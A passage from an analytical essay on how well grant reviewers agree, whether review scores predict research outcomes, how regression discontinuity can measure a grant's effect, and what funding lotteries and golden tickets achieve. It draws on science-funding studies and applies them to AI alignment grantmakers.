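| Jayasinghe and colleagues | 2,331 | 0.19–0.21 | 0.41–0.44 |
| Hesselberg and colleagues | 24,690 | 0.18–0.29 | 0.40–0.55 |
| UK Metascience Unit | one call | 0.18 | 0.40 |
| Erosheva and colleagues | 2,148 | 0.34–0.37 | 0.61–0.64 |

The Spearman–Brown formula gives the figures that the studies did not report. A reliability of 0.2 is therefore near the low end for an ordinary pool, but still realistic.

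Stafford, a psychologist who helped to evaluate a similar trial at Germany's Volkswagen Foundation, is less hopeful about adding reviewers. He writes that no number of extra judgements would have produced a stable ranking there. Taken literally, this is hard to reconcile with the UK result, because the average of enough independent scores does stabilise, but it may well be true for any number of reviewers a foundation could recruit. He guesses that reviewers apply different standards, with some caring most about methods and others about impact. If so, a larger panel would give a steadier average of their preferences, but the funder would still have to decide whether it wanted that average.

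The Norwegian data offer only modest support for the hope that alignment grantmakers will agree more because they know the field and spend longer on each grant. Reviewers who examined an application in depth disagreed about 6 percent less than ordinary panel members, but outside specialists disagreed about 15 percent more. The specialists may have received the hardest applications, and some of their disagreement may be well founded. An alignment funder's applications may also vary more than a science agency's, since a single call can attract both students and established institutes. That would raise reliability across the whole pool without making it any easier to choose between applications near the funding cutoff.

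### How many grants would change hands

In 1981, the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole and the statistician Gary Simon measured how often a new set of reviewers would change a funding decision. They took 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF), 25 funded and 25 rejected in each of chemical dynamics, economics and solid-state physics. New reviewers scored them all, with an average of three or four reviewers per proposal. Decisions based on the new scores would have reversed a quarter of the NSF's. Since coin tosses would have reversed half, the three concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on its merits and half on which reviewers it happened to get.

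Harnad, a psychologist, thought this was an exaggeration. Cole, Cole and Simon had counted a reversal whenever a proposal ranked in the top half on one set of scores and the bottom half on the other. Harnad pointed out that the NSF did not fund half of its proposals, and that its programme directors also read the reviewers' comments. He argued that the count gave no information beyond the correlations between the two sets of average scores, which were 0.60, 0.66 and 0.62.

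He was right about the arithmetic. If scores follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.63 implies that 28 percent of proposals will switch between the top and bottom halves, close to the quarter that the study found. The same arithmetic makes Erosheva's figures less reassuring. Her team's reliability of 0.61 is the expected correlation between the average scores of two separate trios of reviewers. If each trio funded its top 20 percent, only about half of the winners would be the same. Luck matters more when success rates are lower, and many alignment calls reject most applicants.

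Researchers in Australia estimated the role of luck by simulating random variation in the scores of 2,705 health research proposals. Across the simulations, 9 percent of proposals always won funding, 61 percent never did, and 29 percent sometimes did. Of the 620 proposals that the funder had chosen, 59 percent missed out in at least some runs. This figure includes proposals that failed in only one run out of many, so it isn't the chance that each would lose. The reviewers could evidently tell that most of the rejected proposals belonged below the funding line, but luck affected the proposals in the middle, which is where the marginal grants are.

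### Whether training helps

Training can teach people to use a scoring scale. *Grant Peer Review* tested a short video on 75 public health professors, who then matched brief descriptions of proposals to NIH scores. Those who watched the video scored more accurately and agreed with each other more than those who did not, and even experienced reviewers improved. But each description had a correct score, and reviewers who understand the scale may still misjudge what score a research plan deserves.

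The evidence from real applications is weaker. In *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review* (2021), Hesselberg, Fostervold and colleagues randomly gave 42 reviewers at the Foundation Dam either personal reports on their scoring or one general report. The 2026 Norwegian paper cites a reliability of only 0.29 for a single reviewer at a Norwegian funder after an attempt to raise agreement, apparently this trial. It also cites a Cochrane review that found only ten controlled trials of training for grant and journal reviewers, and no clear evidence that any method works.

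Training reviewers may do little to reduce disagreement. Correcting every score at the four Norwegian funders for the reviewer's general harshness or leniency would have reduced disagreement by only about 1.5 percent. Most of the disagreement came from how particular reviewers judged particular applications. Clearer criteria and worked examples of what each score means might help with that, but Hesselberg and colleagues expect small gains.

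### A blind test for an alignment funder

There is no well-known case of an alignment funder having its applications scored more than once, independently, and publishing the scores. Coefficient Giving has shown interest in such questions by co-funding, under its old name, a £5 million UK research call on how science funding works. The Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons already collect numerical judgements from several evaluators, so they could probably start measuring agreement with data they already have, if they kept the numbers from before any discussion.

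Other funders could run a cheap test during an open call. After the usual team has scored the applications, but before the funder announces results, a second team scores a sample without seeing the first team's scores or verdicts. The timing matters because alignment is a small field and everyone soon knows who got money. The second team needs the application and any factual notes from interviews, with the investigator's conclusions removed. Its members should score separately, on the same scale as the first team, and some should come from outside the funder's usual circle so that agreement based on shared tastes isn't mistaken for accuracy.

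A sample of 60 might include 20 applications just above the funding bar, 20 just below it, 10 of the best and 10 from the bottom half. If three people each spend two hours on every application, the test takes 360 hours, or nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

The share of decisions near the bar that a second team would reverse is a nearly useless measure of agreement. In the bell-curve example, three reviewers score each application and the top 20 percent are funded. If a second team were asked to fund half of the applications ranked between the top 10 and the top 30 percent, it would reverse about 47 percent of the first team's decisions, compared with 50 percent if the scores were pure noise. A funder would need around 800 borderline applications to detect that difference.

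The funder would learn more from how much the new reviewers agree *with one another* about the 40 borderline applications. If they agree strongly, the first team probably missed real differences, and another round of review near the bar would be worthwhile. If they hardly agree at all, the funder could decide these cases faster and spend the time looking for better applications. With 40 applications, the estimate of agreement would be accurate only to within about 0.2 either way, so the funder should repeat the test over several funding calls.

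Reviewers may disagree about borderline applications only because those applications are similar in quality (restriction of range). The 20 applications from the extremes keep the funder from mistaking this for a faulty review process. If the second team clearly prefers the best ten to the bottom ten, the process works and the borderline applications are close. Otherwise, the funder has reason to distrust its whole ranking, including the grants it felt sure about.

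## Whether review scores and grants predict later results

Reviewers could agree perfectly and all be wrong, so a funder also needs its scores to have predictive validity, meaning they predict the later results of the work. Researchers measure this by comparing the scores with papers, citations or patents several years later.

Even accurate forecasts would not show what a grant achieves, because strong applicants tend to do well with or without the money. In 2014, *The Impact of Funding through the RF President’s Grants for Young Scientists* pooled results from several competitions for medical research grants. Winners published 15.0 papers on average before the competition and 17.6 in the four or five years after the decision, while rejected applicants went from 11.3 to 12.9. Winners' output therefore rose by about one paper more than rejected applicants' output, and only that difference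 can be credited to the grants. The other 3.7 papers of the final gap were there before the competition, because reviewers had picked people who already published more.

COSSA (2015), an association of American social science societies, distinguished in briefing slides on NIH peer review between giving the best scores to the best projects and giving them to the best projects that would not otherwise be funded. Most research on review scores tests whether they identify the best projects. A funder deciding on its marginal grant also needs to know what difference the money would make.

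### What NIH scores predict

In 2015 the economists Danielle Li and Leila Agha published the largest test of NIH scores, covering 137,215 R01 grants funded between 1980 and 2008. Each application's percentile score ranked it against others from the same committee, with 0 as the best. Li and Agha compared grants from the same committee and year, and adjusted for the applicant's publications, earlier grants, career stage and institution. A score about 10 points worse went with 7 percent fewer papers, 15 percent fewer citations, 14 percent fewer patents and 19 percent fewer papers in the most-cited 1 percent. The gap in citations was 20 percent before they adjusted for the applicant's record, and most of it remained afterwards, so reviewers apparently saw something in the applications that a CV would not have shown them.

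In *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016) reanalysed the same data and reached a much more pessimistic conclusion. They kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better, because the NIH by then seldom funded anything worse. Among these, the score explained about 1 percent of the variation in citations. If someone drew one grant at random from the more-cited half and one from the less-cited half, the more-cited grant would have the better score about 54 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. Of the 1,987 grants with a perfect score of 0, 17 percent produced no citations.

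These results are compatible. Fang and colleagues also found that each one-point improvement in score went with 9.6 more citations on average, so a ten-point improvement went with about 96, which is large next to the average of 291 citations per grant in Li and Agha's data. But citations per grant had a standard deviation of 574, so a gap of 96 is very hard to see between just two grants. Li and Agha measured an average over many thousands of grants, while Fang's team measured how often a funder would guess right about a single one. Fang's team had also dropped the worst scores, which weakens any correlation by restricting the range of scores.

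Fang and colleagues suspect that some of the remaining correlation is spurious, because newer papers collect more citations and the NIH became choosier, so newer grants also have better scores. This is a fair concern about raw correlations, but Li and Agha compared grants from the same year. Fang and colleagues' stronger objection is that the NIH often cuts the budget when it funds an application despite a poor score, and the smaller budget may explain some of the weaker results.

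For a funder deciding how much to spend, the average result matters more than the odds for any one grant. Without adjusting for the applicant's record, Li and Agha's estimate implies that an application at the 20th percentile leads to about 19 percent fewer citations than one at the 10th. If the NIH doubled the share of applications it funds from 10 to 20 percent, the expected citations of its marginal grant would fall by about a fifth. That is close to the bell-curve example with a strong pool, where doubling the budget cut marginal value by 15 percent.

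The evidence is less reassuring for a funder that hopes for rare, enormous successes. Grants with the best scores, near 0, produced 0.05 more papers in the most-cited 0.1 percent than grants with scores near 10, enough to double the average number. Between scores of 20 and 30, the difference was 0.0004. Scores helped to predict these papers among the very best applications but gave almost no help among weaker ones, where a funder with a growing budget makes its marginal grants.

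Li and Agha also found that the grants with scores worse than 50, about 1 percent of the total, did better than their scores predicted. NIH staff had presumably picked these by hand for some reason that the panel missed. This modestly supports letting grantmakers overrule a score, at least if they do so rarely.

### The rejected projects

Both teams studied only grants that the NIH had funded. Li and Agha did this on purpose, because money itself helps people publish, so comparing funded with rejected applicants would have mixed up the reviewers' skill with the effect of the grant.

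Leaving out rejected projects causes other problems, which Wang describes in the golden-ticket study. The data contain few low scores, and staff usually had a reason for each grant they made below the funding line, so those grants don't represent the other applications below it. Winners and funders also often renegotiate a project after the review, so the scientist may not do exactly the work that reviewers scored. Wang could avoid these problems because he studied finished papers, which exist whether or not a conference accepts them, whereas a rejected research plan may never lead to anything citable.

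Most tests of grant review have found that it predicts later results poorly. *The Costs of Competition in Distributing Scarce Research Funds* (Schweiger, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) surveys this research and reports either no relationship or a weak one between review scores and later citations. It also describes a study of biological and social scientists in which the best rejected applicants had higher citation impact than an equal number of winners. The funder had clearly turned away some excellent people, but that doesn't necessarily mean the reviewers chose badly. Rejected applicants usually far outnumber winners, so the most-cited among them will look impressive even if the reviewers did a decent job.

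The American Recovery and Reinvestment Act, the stimulus law of 2009, let the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute fund 165 R01 applications that had missed its funding cutoff, in addition to 458 that had met it. According to Wang, the extra grants were shorter and smaller, but researchers found no clear difference in citation impact per million dollars. Few studies measure the effect of a larger budget more directly. Still, citations vary so much that a comparison of this size could have missed a substantial gap, and some of the 165 might have found funding elsewhere without the stimulus.

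### How to compare applicants at the line

Regression discontinuity is a way to estimate what a grant changes. Suppose a funder scores 1,000 applications from 0 to 100 and pays for every one that scores at least 70. Five years later, an analyst counts the papers of all 1,000 applicants and plots them against the scores. The analyst then fits one line through the applicants below 70 and another through those above. If the left-hand line reaches 10 papers at a score of 70 and the right-hand line starts at 12, the grant caused about two papers:

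effect at the funding line = expected result just above it − expected result just below it

This works because an applicant who scored 69.9 hardly differs from one who scored 70.1, except that only one of them got the grant. Noise in reviewers' scores makes ranking applicants harder, but it helps here because it makes winning near the line partly a matter of luck. On the same plot, the slope of the lines shows how well scores predict results, and the jump at 70 shows the effect of the grant.

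The method fails if someone can move a favoured applicant across the cutoff. An analyst can check for this by looking at the applicants' papers from before the competition. If those also show a jump at 70, the applicants on either side already differed before the grants were made. The method also fails if anything besides the grant that affects the results changes at the cutoff.

Many funders make exceptions, so the line affects an applicant's chance of a grant but doesn't fully determine who gets one. Suppose the chance rises from 20 percent just below the line to 80 percent just above it, and the average number of papers per applicant rises by 0.6. The line decides the outcome for 60 percent of these applicants, so the effect per grant is 0.6/0.6, or one paper. Economists call this version fuzzy regression discontinuity.

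The estimate applies only to applicants near the funding cutoff. This is usually a drawback, but these are the applicants a funder needs to know about when judging its marginal grants.

However, the method can't detect how a competition affects everyone who enters it. *Evaluating Threshold Policies in Randomized Threshold Designs* (2026) examines a school scholarship for the top 15 percent of pupils. Receiving the scholarship seems to have helped modestly, but the competition seems to have lowered achievement, perhaps because so few pupils could hope to win. Comparing pupils just above and just below the cutoff would show only the benefit, because both groups faced the same competition. A grant call could do similar harm if many researchers changed their plans to suit the funder and most of them received no grant.

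### What the money changed

Grants have small measured effects on how much academic scientists publish. *The impact of research grant funding on scientific productivity* (Jacob and Lefgren, 2011) covers all applications for NIH R01 grants from 1980 to 2000, both funded and unfunded. A grant of about $1.7 million led to one additional paper over the next five years, an increase of 7 percent, which implies that a typical applicant would have published about 14 papers without it. Crediting the grant with all 15 papers would put the cost at about $110,000 per paper, but the grant added only one paper, at a cost of $1.7 million.

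Other countries and fields show a similar pattern. Benavente and colleagues (2012) found that grants from Chile's national research fund led to more papers but not better ones. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) found that scholars published more after receiving NSF education grants, but their papers did not appear in more highly cited journals, and citations per paper probably fell. This study compared changes over time rather than applicants just above and below a funding cutoff, so it is weaker evidence that the grants caused these results.

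*The Matthew effect in science funding* (Bol, de Vaan and van de Rijt, 2018) studied a Dutch programme that gives €250,000 to researchers who have recently finished a PhD. Every winner had a higher score than every loser, which makes the programme well suited to comparing applicants just above and below the funding line. Applicants with better ranks had more papers and citations, both before and after the competition, but neither measure jumped at the line. This suggests that the ranking helped predict who would do well, while the grant made no visible difference to their output.

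Winning the grant did change their careers. Of those who narrowly won, 26 percent later won a mid-career grant, compared with 10 percent of those who narrowly lost. Over eight years, the narrow winners received about €180,000 more in further grants, and 28 percent of them eventually became full professors, compared with 19 percent of the narrow losers. Part of the reason was that fewer losers applied for the mid-career grant, 40 percent compared with 59 percent of winners.

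In the Dutch data, grantees later received support from other funders even though the original grant had no measurable effect on their research. An alignment funder could therefore be misled if it took such support as a sign that its own grant had helped the research.

Grants made a much bigger difference to small energy companies. *Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used rankings from the US Department of Energy's small-business programme, which first gives companies up to $150,000 to test an idea. Winning roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. *Analysis of the U.S. Department of Energy's Energy Efficiency & Renewable Energy* (Howell 2019) found that winning also raised patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, by about 250 percent. Winners had 15 percent more revenue and 19 percent more employees than they would have had otherwise.

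Companies that won the first grant could apply for a second of up to $1 million. The second grant doubled their citation-weighted patents but had no clear effect on revenue, jobs or wages. Per dollar, the first grant produced about ten times as many citation-weighted patents as the second. Too few companies applied for the second grant to compare those just above and below the funding cutoff, so Howell simply compared winners with losers, which probably overstates the second grant's effect. Almost 40 percent of first-stage winners did not apply for it, according to NBER's *Mechanisms and Impacts of Innovation Policy*, so the companies that did may have had fewer other options.

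The first grant helped most when a company was young or short of cash, and its effect on patents shrank by 20 percent with each earlier award the company had won. Howell thinks the money mattered more than the approval that came with it. Evidence from Europe supports this. Santoleri et al. found that research grants had sizable effects on small companies there, but companies that received only an official stamp of quality did no better.

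### Near misses who did better

One well-known result seems to show that a grant can make research worse. *Early-career setback and future career impact* (Wang, Jones and Wang, 2019) compared junior scientists who narrowly won or narrowly missed an NIH R01 grant between 1990 and 2005. Among those who stayed in the NIH system, both groups published about the same number of papers over the next ten years. But in the first five years, 16.1 percent of the near misses' papers reached the most-cited 5 percent in their field, compared with 13.3 percent of the narrow winners' papers.

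A near miss also raised a scientist's chance of leaving the NIH system for good by 12.6 percentage points. If the weakest near-miss scientists left, those who remained would look better even if rejection had not improved their work. To test this, Wang and colleagues removed near winners with the fewest hit papers until both groups had lost the same share of people. The near-miss scientists still did better, so the team concluded that the setback itself had probably improved the work of those who persevered.

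A much larger comparison casts doubt on this. Vincent Traag's team at the Research on Research Institute (RoRI) analysed more than 100,000 applications to 14 programmes at six funders (RoRI, *Largest study of its kind shows that the ‘Matthew effect’ in science*). Among applicants who later applied again, near misses had a higher citation impact in the meantime than near winners. The difference disappeared when the team included those who never reapplied.

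Suppose 100 near winners and 100 near misses are equally able. Half the people in each group write hit papers 10 percent of the time, and the other half 20 percent of the time. Fifty people from each group reapply. If the winners who reapply are a typical half of their group, 15 percent of their papers are hits. If near misses reapply mainly when their work is going well, 40 of the fifty might be from the stronger half, and then 18 percent of their papers are hits. The near misses who reapply do better even though rejection improved no one. The correction that Wang and colleagues used would not remove this difference, because equal numbers reapplied from each group.

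Traag's team also found a smaller effect on later funding than Bol and colleagues had. Overall, 26 percent of early winners later won another grant, compared with 15 percent of early losers. Among applicants close to the funding cutoff, the figures were 20 and 18 percent. Most of the remaining gap came from winners applying more often, and there was little sign that reviewers favoured them.

So a funder should not conclude that its marginal grants to young researchers do harm. It should also count the people who stop applying, since a grant may do much of its good by keeping someone in the field. That could matter a great deal in alignment, where a researcher who doesn't get a grant can easily find a well-paid job doing something else.

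### When losers find other money

Jacob and Lefgren attribute the small effect they found to competition among funders. If the NIH turns down a good scientist, another funder often pays, so the scientist does much the same work as one who won an NIH grant.

In the near-miss study, an R01 was worth about $1.3 million over five years, but near winners received only about $0.27 million more from the NIH in those years than near misses did. Many near misses presumably won NIH money with a later application. Comparing applicants just above and below the funding line therefore measured the effect of roughly a fifth of a grant. If the same fraction applies to Jacob and Lefgren's applicants, the extra paper came from about $340,000 of extra money.

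By paying for the winner, the NIH left the remaining $1.36 million for other scientists, whom the comparison doesn't cover. If they used it equally well, the grant led to five papers in total, including four by those other scientists, but if they wasted it, the total was one. Regression discontinuity estimates only the effect on the applicant, so the funder has to estimate the value of the freed money separately.

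Because Coefficient Giving dominates AI safety funding, an applicant it rejects has fewer other places to apply than an American biologist rejected by the NIH, and smaller funders may treat the rejection as a warning. We should therefore expect a larger jump in later results at Coefficient's funding cutoff than at the NIH's. A small jump would be worse news for Coefficient than it was for the NIH, because Coefficient could less easily assume that other funders had paid for the rejected applicants' work.

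But a job can also substitute for a grant. AI companies hire alignment researchers, and some rejected applicants could do similar work there with a higher salary and more computing power. Coefficient's money also reaches people through other funds, so an applicant it narrowly rejects may still get a grant from the same donors. A small fund's problem is closer to the NIH's, since a larger funder might support its best rejected applicants.

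A grant's effect probably varies most with the type of applicant. An unknown researcher with no savings and no other backers resembles Howell's young energy companies, and a grant may decide whether the work happens. An established lab with several donors is more like a biologist who can apply to many funders. Nobody has tested this in alignment, but a funder with enough newcomers and established groups has reason to estimate the effect separately for each.

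### Citations and reduced risk

Nearly all of these studies measure scientists' success by papers and citations. Even Wang and colleagues, whose main result depends on citations, call citations "an imperfect proxy at best". Li and Agha wanted to link NIH grants to health and survival but found it too difficult.

Citations are an even weaker measure of whether a grant makes AI safer, because authors cite papers for many reasons. Training AI models on human feedback came partly from alignment research, and companies adopted it because it made chatbots more useful. Papers about it are heavily cited, but people still disagree about whether the method lowered the risk from AI. Some valuable work, such as a security test inside a company or advice to a government, gets no citations because it never becomes public. The field is also growing so fast that a paper from 2026 may gather more citations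 than an equally good one from 2022.

Citations also vary too much to be a useful test in a small field. If an alignment funder's grants had the same average and spread of citations as the NIH's, the funder would need about 1,500 applicants on each side of its funding cutoff to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference in citations.

A yes-or-no outcome needs far fewer applicants. If 70 percent of marginal winners and 50 percent of near misses still worked on AI safety two years later, about 90 people in each group would be enough to detect the difference in a plain comparison. A regression discontinuity, which also has to estimate the slopes on each side of the funding cutoff, could need four times as many. The measure is crude, since someone can work on AI safety for years and achieve nothing, but it suits grants meant to bring people into the field.

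For research grants, a funder could ask experts to judge the later work of winners and near misses without telling the experts who got money. They would probably recognise some of the projects, and they would disagree with each other, as other reviewers do. But they could consider whether a result was true and useful, which citation counts don't measure. The funder has to collect data on its chosen outcome in the same way for both groups, so it can't rely on progress reports if only winners write them.

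### Records that alignment funders would need

Few alignment funders keep rejected applicants' scores in a form that anyone could analyse, and many of their grants have no cutoff score. In active grantmaking, for example, there are no applicants who narrowly missed funding to compare grantees with. Regression discontinuity is therefore mainly useful for open calls, where hundreds of people apply for the same kind of grant.

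In an open call, reviewers should enter their scores before anyone knows the funding cutoff. Howell could trust the energy department's rankings because its officials ranked the companies without knowing how many would win. An alignment grantmaker who scores a friend's project after the budget is set can add the few tenths of a point it needs to be funded. The funder should save the original scores, the cutoff, any later changes and the reason for each exception.

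The funder also needs to know what happened to rejected applicants. The application form could ask all applicants for permission to contact them two and five years later. The questions should cover what they are working on, who pays for it, how much they received and whether they joined an AI company. Information about other funding matters as much as results, because without it the funder can't tell a useless grant from one that somebody else would have replaced. Rejected applicants will be less inclined to reply, so the funder should also search public sources for both groups.

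The funding line will move as budgets grow. Howell dealt with this by combining many small competitions, which averaged 11 applicants and fewer than two winners, and measuring each company's rank relative to the line in its own competition. An alignment funder could combine its calls in the same way, but the result would be an average over several lines. If the funder had lowered its line since 2024, this average would probably overstate what its newest marginal grants achieve.

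A funder that keeps good records can learn from changes in its funding line. If it uses the same scale every year, some applications that would have failed in 2024 will pass in 2026. The funder can compare the effect of grants at the old line with the effect at the new one to see whether the value of its marginal grants has dropped. The comparison will be rough, because AI changes so much in two years that the same project may be worth more or less than before.

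Most alignment funders are too small to do this alone, but they could set up something like RoRI's Funder Data Platform, which let the six funders in Traag's study combine confidential records for analysis. Traag's team could not follow people from one funder to another, so it could not see whether rejected applicants had found money elsewhere. Alignment has few enough funders that they could match their applicants, with permission, and find out how often people narrowly rejected by one funder get a grant from another.

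## Funding lotteries as a way to choose and a way to measure

Comparing applicants just above and below a funding line works only because luck partly decides who wins. Some science funders now use luck deliberately, drawing lots among applications they can't confidently rank. They usually do this for fairness or to save reviewers' time, but a draw also creates two groups that differ only by chance, so funders can estimate the effect of a grant by comparing the groups' later results.

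### What each design costs

In a lottery above a threshold, reviewers reject the weak applications and all the others have the same chance of winning. The British Academy and Germany's Volkswagen Foundation use this design. In a tie-break, the funder ranks applications as usual and draws lots only among the few at the funding line, as the Swiss National Science Foundation does. Britain's Natural Environment Research Council (NERC) uses a design in between. It funds its top-rated applications directly and draws lots among the next tier (NERC, 2025).

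The design matters a great deal. Suppose three reviewers score each application, as in the bell-curve example, and the funder can fund 20 percent of applications.

| Design | Who enters the draw | Average true value of grants | Same, with heavy tails |
|---|---|---|---|
| No lottery | Nobody | 0.92 | 53 |
| Tie-break | Applications ranked between the top 15 and top 25 percent | 0.90 | 52 |
| Best funded directly | The top 10 percent win, and the next 30 percent enter | 0.80 | 49 |
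| Lottery above a threshold | The top 60 percent | 0.42 | 23 |

The tie-break loses almost no value, because the applications in the draw have similar expected values. The threshold lottery discards everything the reviewers learned about differences within the top 60 percent, so its average grant is worth less than 0.55, the value of the marginal grant without a lottery. The loss is proportionally smaller in a strong pool. If an average application were worth 2 units instead of 0, the threshold lottery would lower the average grant's value from 2.92 to 2.42.

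A higher threshold also reduces the loss, but Golberg (2022), in *Arma 2022*, points out that it saves less work and may just move reviewers' biases into the screening stage.

### How the Swiss find ties

A funder that wants to break ties by lottery has to decide which applications are tied. Heyard and colleagues developed a statistical method for this at the Swiss National Science Foundation. Their model treats each score as the sum of the panel's overall average, the proposal's quality, the reviewer's harshness or leniency, and random error. Fitting the model to all the scores gives a range of plausible qualities for each proposal and the probability that any one proposal is better than another.

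The funder then calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each rival is better. Suppose A has a 60 percent chance of being better than B and a 90 percent chance of being better than C, and B has an 80 percent chance of being better than C. A's expected rank is 1 + 0.4 + 0.1 = 1.5. B's is 1.8 and C's is 2.7. If the scores were pure noise, all three would have an expected rank of 2.

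If a funder has money for ten grants, the provisional funding line is the expected rank of the tenth-best proposal. Each proposal also has a 50 percent credible interval, a range with a 50 percent probability of containing its true rank. A proposal is funded if its whole interval is better than the line and rejected if its whole interval is worse. Proposals whose intervals include the line enter the lottery.

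Heyard's team tried the method on 79 fellowship applications that five panels had discussed in 2020, when there was money for 32 fellowships. Three panels had no ties. In each of the other two, four applications would have entered a draw for two fellowships, so chance would have decided only four of the 32 awards. The draws are this small partly because the team used narrow 50 percent intervals, which it calls "a political choice", made because lotteries are controversial. With 95 percent intervals, many more applications would have entered the draw.

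### When a funder has a reason to randomise

In *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2025) object to both the threshold lottery and the Swiss method. They think neither applicants nor funders should accept that, in a threshold lottery, a proposal every reviewer thought outstanding can lose to one that barely passed.

They object to the Swiss method on mathematical grounds. They prove that if a funder fully trusts its statistical model, some fixed choice is always at least as good in expectation as a lottery. A lottery's expected value is an average over the sets of grants it might pick, so it can't be higher than the expected value of the best set. If the model gives one proposal even a slightly higher expected value than another, such a funder should choose the higher one.

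A funder has a reason to randomise when it doesn't trust any model enough to calculate probabilities. Suppose it can give each proposal only a range of possible quality, such as from its lowest score to its highest, and it has money for one of two proposals whose ranges overlap. If it chooses one outright, it may choose the worse proposal, whereas a coin toss gives it a 50 percent chance of choosing the better one, whichever that is.

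Goldberg and colleagues built a method called MERIT on this idea. It sets each proposal's chance of winning to maximise the expected number of truly top proposals picked in the worst case, which is the least favourable ranking the ranges allow. It also never picks a proposal over one whose range lies entirely above its own. In simulations based on the Swiss model, MERIT did about as well on average as the Swiss method. In the worst case, its expected share of top proposals was up to 19 percentage points higher.

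For an alignment funder, the guarantee is more useful than the full method. MERIT assumes that every proposal costs the same, and it accounts only for which proposal is better, not by how much. When the value of grants is heavy-tailed, the size of the difference matters most. On the real Swiss data, MERIT would have put 3.4 percent of proposals in the draw, compared with 3.7 percent under the Swiss method, so the simpler Swiss rule loses little there.

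Both methods can give odd results when a budget grows. In the Swiss data, raising the number of grants from 89 to 90 under the Swiss method cut some proposals' chance of winning from 75 to 52 percent, because the funding line moved and more proposals entered the draw. A funder should therefore fix its budget for a call before working out which proposals are tied.

### What happened when funders drew lots

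The British Academy began drawing lots for its Small Research Grants, worth up to £10,000, in 2022. Applications then rose by about 70 percent, according to the Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025). About 60 percent of applications passed the quality threshold in each round. If the number of grants stayed the same, the average applicant's chance fell by about 40 percent.

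Researchers of Asian or Asian British heritage went from 13 to 19 percent of applicants and from 11 to 17 percent of winners. Black or Black British researchers went from 3 to 4 percent of applicants and from 2 to 3 percent of winners. Since the shares of applicants and winners rose by the same amounts, most of the change apparently came from who applied rather than how the academy chose. The trial had no comparison group, so the lottery may not have caused the whole change. The academy has extended the trial to 2028, partly because it does not yet know how the research turned out.

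NERC could check the effects of its draw more directly. White, male and non-disabled applicants had higher success rates both before and after the change. The gaps were smaller afterwards, but none of the reductions was statistically significant, and they were partly due to luck. A typical draw would have left gaps of about 4 percentage points by sex, 12 by ethnicity and 8 by disability, while the actual draw left about 2, 9 and 7. Even a lottery among all fundable applications could have done little to close the gaps, because they had mostly arisen when reviewers scored the applications.

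The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) awards some of its 1000 Ideas grants for unusual research by lottery. The grants provide up to €175,000 for two years, and about 7 percent of applicants succeed. Reviewers don't see applicants' names. The fund's board screens the proposals, and an international jury decides which are fundable before any draw. *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program* (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared winners with unfunded applicants and with winners of the fund's ordinary grants. The programme's winners afterwards combined distant fields more often than either group. On average they had no more citations than the ordinary grantees, but their citations varied more, as one would expect from riskier projects.

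We can't attribute these results to the lottery, because the programme also has anonymous review, small grants and an explicit tolerance of failure. The evaluation does report that novelty counted for more under the lottery and past citations for less. The citation finding is nearly true by definition, since citations don't affect a fair draw. But novelty doesn't affect a fair draw either, so the novelty finding must reflect either chance or which proposals the jury let into the draw. Vingre and colleagues warn that few applications reached the draw and treat these results as only indicative.

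Winners had also attracted €47.5 million in further funding, about three times what the programme had spent. But the Dutch grants showed that further funding can follow a grant that made no visible difference to the research.

### Whether applicants think it fair

In *Funding high-risk research*, Vingre reports that many of the Austrian researchers interviewed by the evaluators said competitive funding already contains "hidden randomness" and that the lottery merely made it visible. Wang cites a survey in which applicants to a New Zealand lottery supported using chance by about two to one. The British Academy's chief executive reports that rejected applicants accept the result more readily, according to Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

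The University of Leeds got a less favourable response when it tried a lottery for small internal grants. Davies and Ingram's *Sceptics and champions* reports questionnaire responses from 12 applicants. Four were not at all convinced by the reasons for the lottery, and two of those four had won. Three said it had put them off applying, mostly because they did not want chance to decide the outcome of careful work. Reviewers were more positive, but four of the seven who answered had spent as long on each application as usual. The draw had only six applications and one winner, so these are mostly opinions about the idea of a lottery.

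The UK Metascience Unit, which ran its own trials and simulations, concluded in 2025 that the evidence does not show partial randomisation to be "a highly impactful and effective tool". That seems right when lotteries are used to choose grants. They may attract different applicants, but nobody has shown that they pick better research, and it is uncertain whether they save reviewers time. A funder that can already rank applications well and has no interest in measurement has little reason to use a lottery.

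### Letting one enthusiast decide

Golden tickets, which let one reviewer overrule the rest of the panel, are another way to decide close calls. The details of Wang's test on rejected conference papers show how widely his negative result applies.

For each rejected paper, Wang took the gap between its highest and second-highest scores, then removed the part predicted by the paper's average score and number of reviewers. He ranked each year's rejected papers by what remained and simulated accepting the top ones, up to 10 percent of the number the conference had accepted, then did the same using the average score. Papers picked by average score were 7.75 percentile points higher in citations than those picked for having one unusually enthusiastic reviewer, with a 95 percent interval from 4.35 to 11.09.

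In a second test, Wang compared pairs of papers with the same average score, number of reviewers and year. In each pair, at least one reviewer had scored the first paper above the estimated acceptance line, and none had scored the second above it. Among the 698 pairs with citation records for both papers, the citation difference was only 0.17 points, with an interval from −2.60 to 2.76. A single high score therefore added almost nothing to the average score as a predictor of later citations.

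Wang's figures also show how quickly runners-up get worse. When he added 1 percent more places and filled them by average score, the added papers did 10.7 points better than a random draw. With 10 percent more places, they did 6.6 points better. This implies that after the first 1 percent, each further slice was about 6 points better than random, with little sign of decline. A conference that wanted to expand would have done better to keep going down its list than to hold a lottery over all its rejected papers, which would have wasted the information in the scores.

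So an alignment funder should not approve a grant merely because one score is much higher than the others, but it could still give more weight to someone who knows more. At ARPA-E, an American energy research agency, programme directors choose projects without a panel. Wang cites a study which found that they favoured proposals that divided reviewers, and that short-term results were not significantly worse. The directors may have known things that the scores did not reflect, as an alignment grantmaker might after weeks of investigation.

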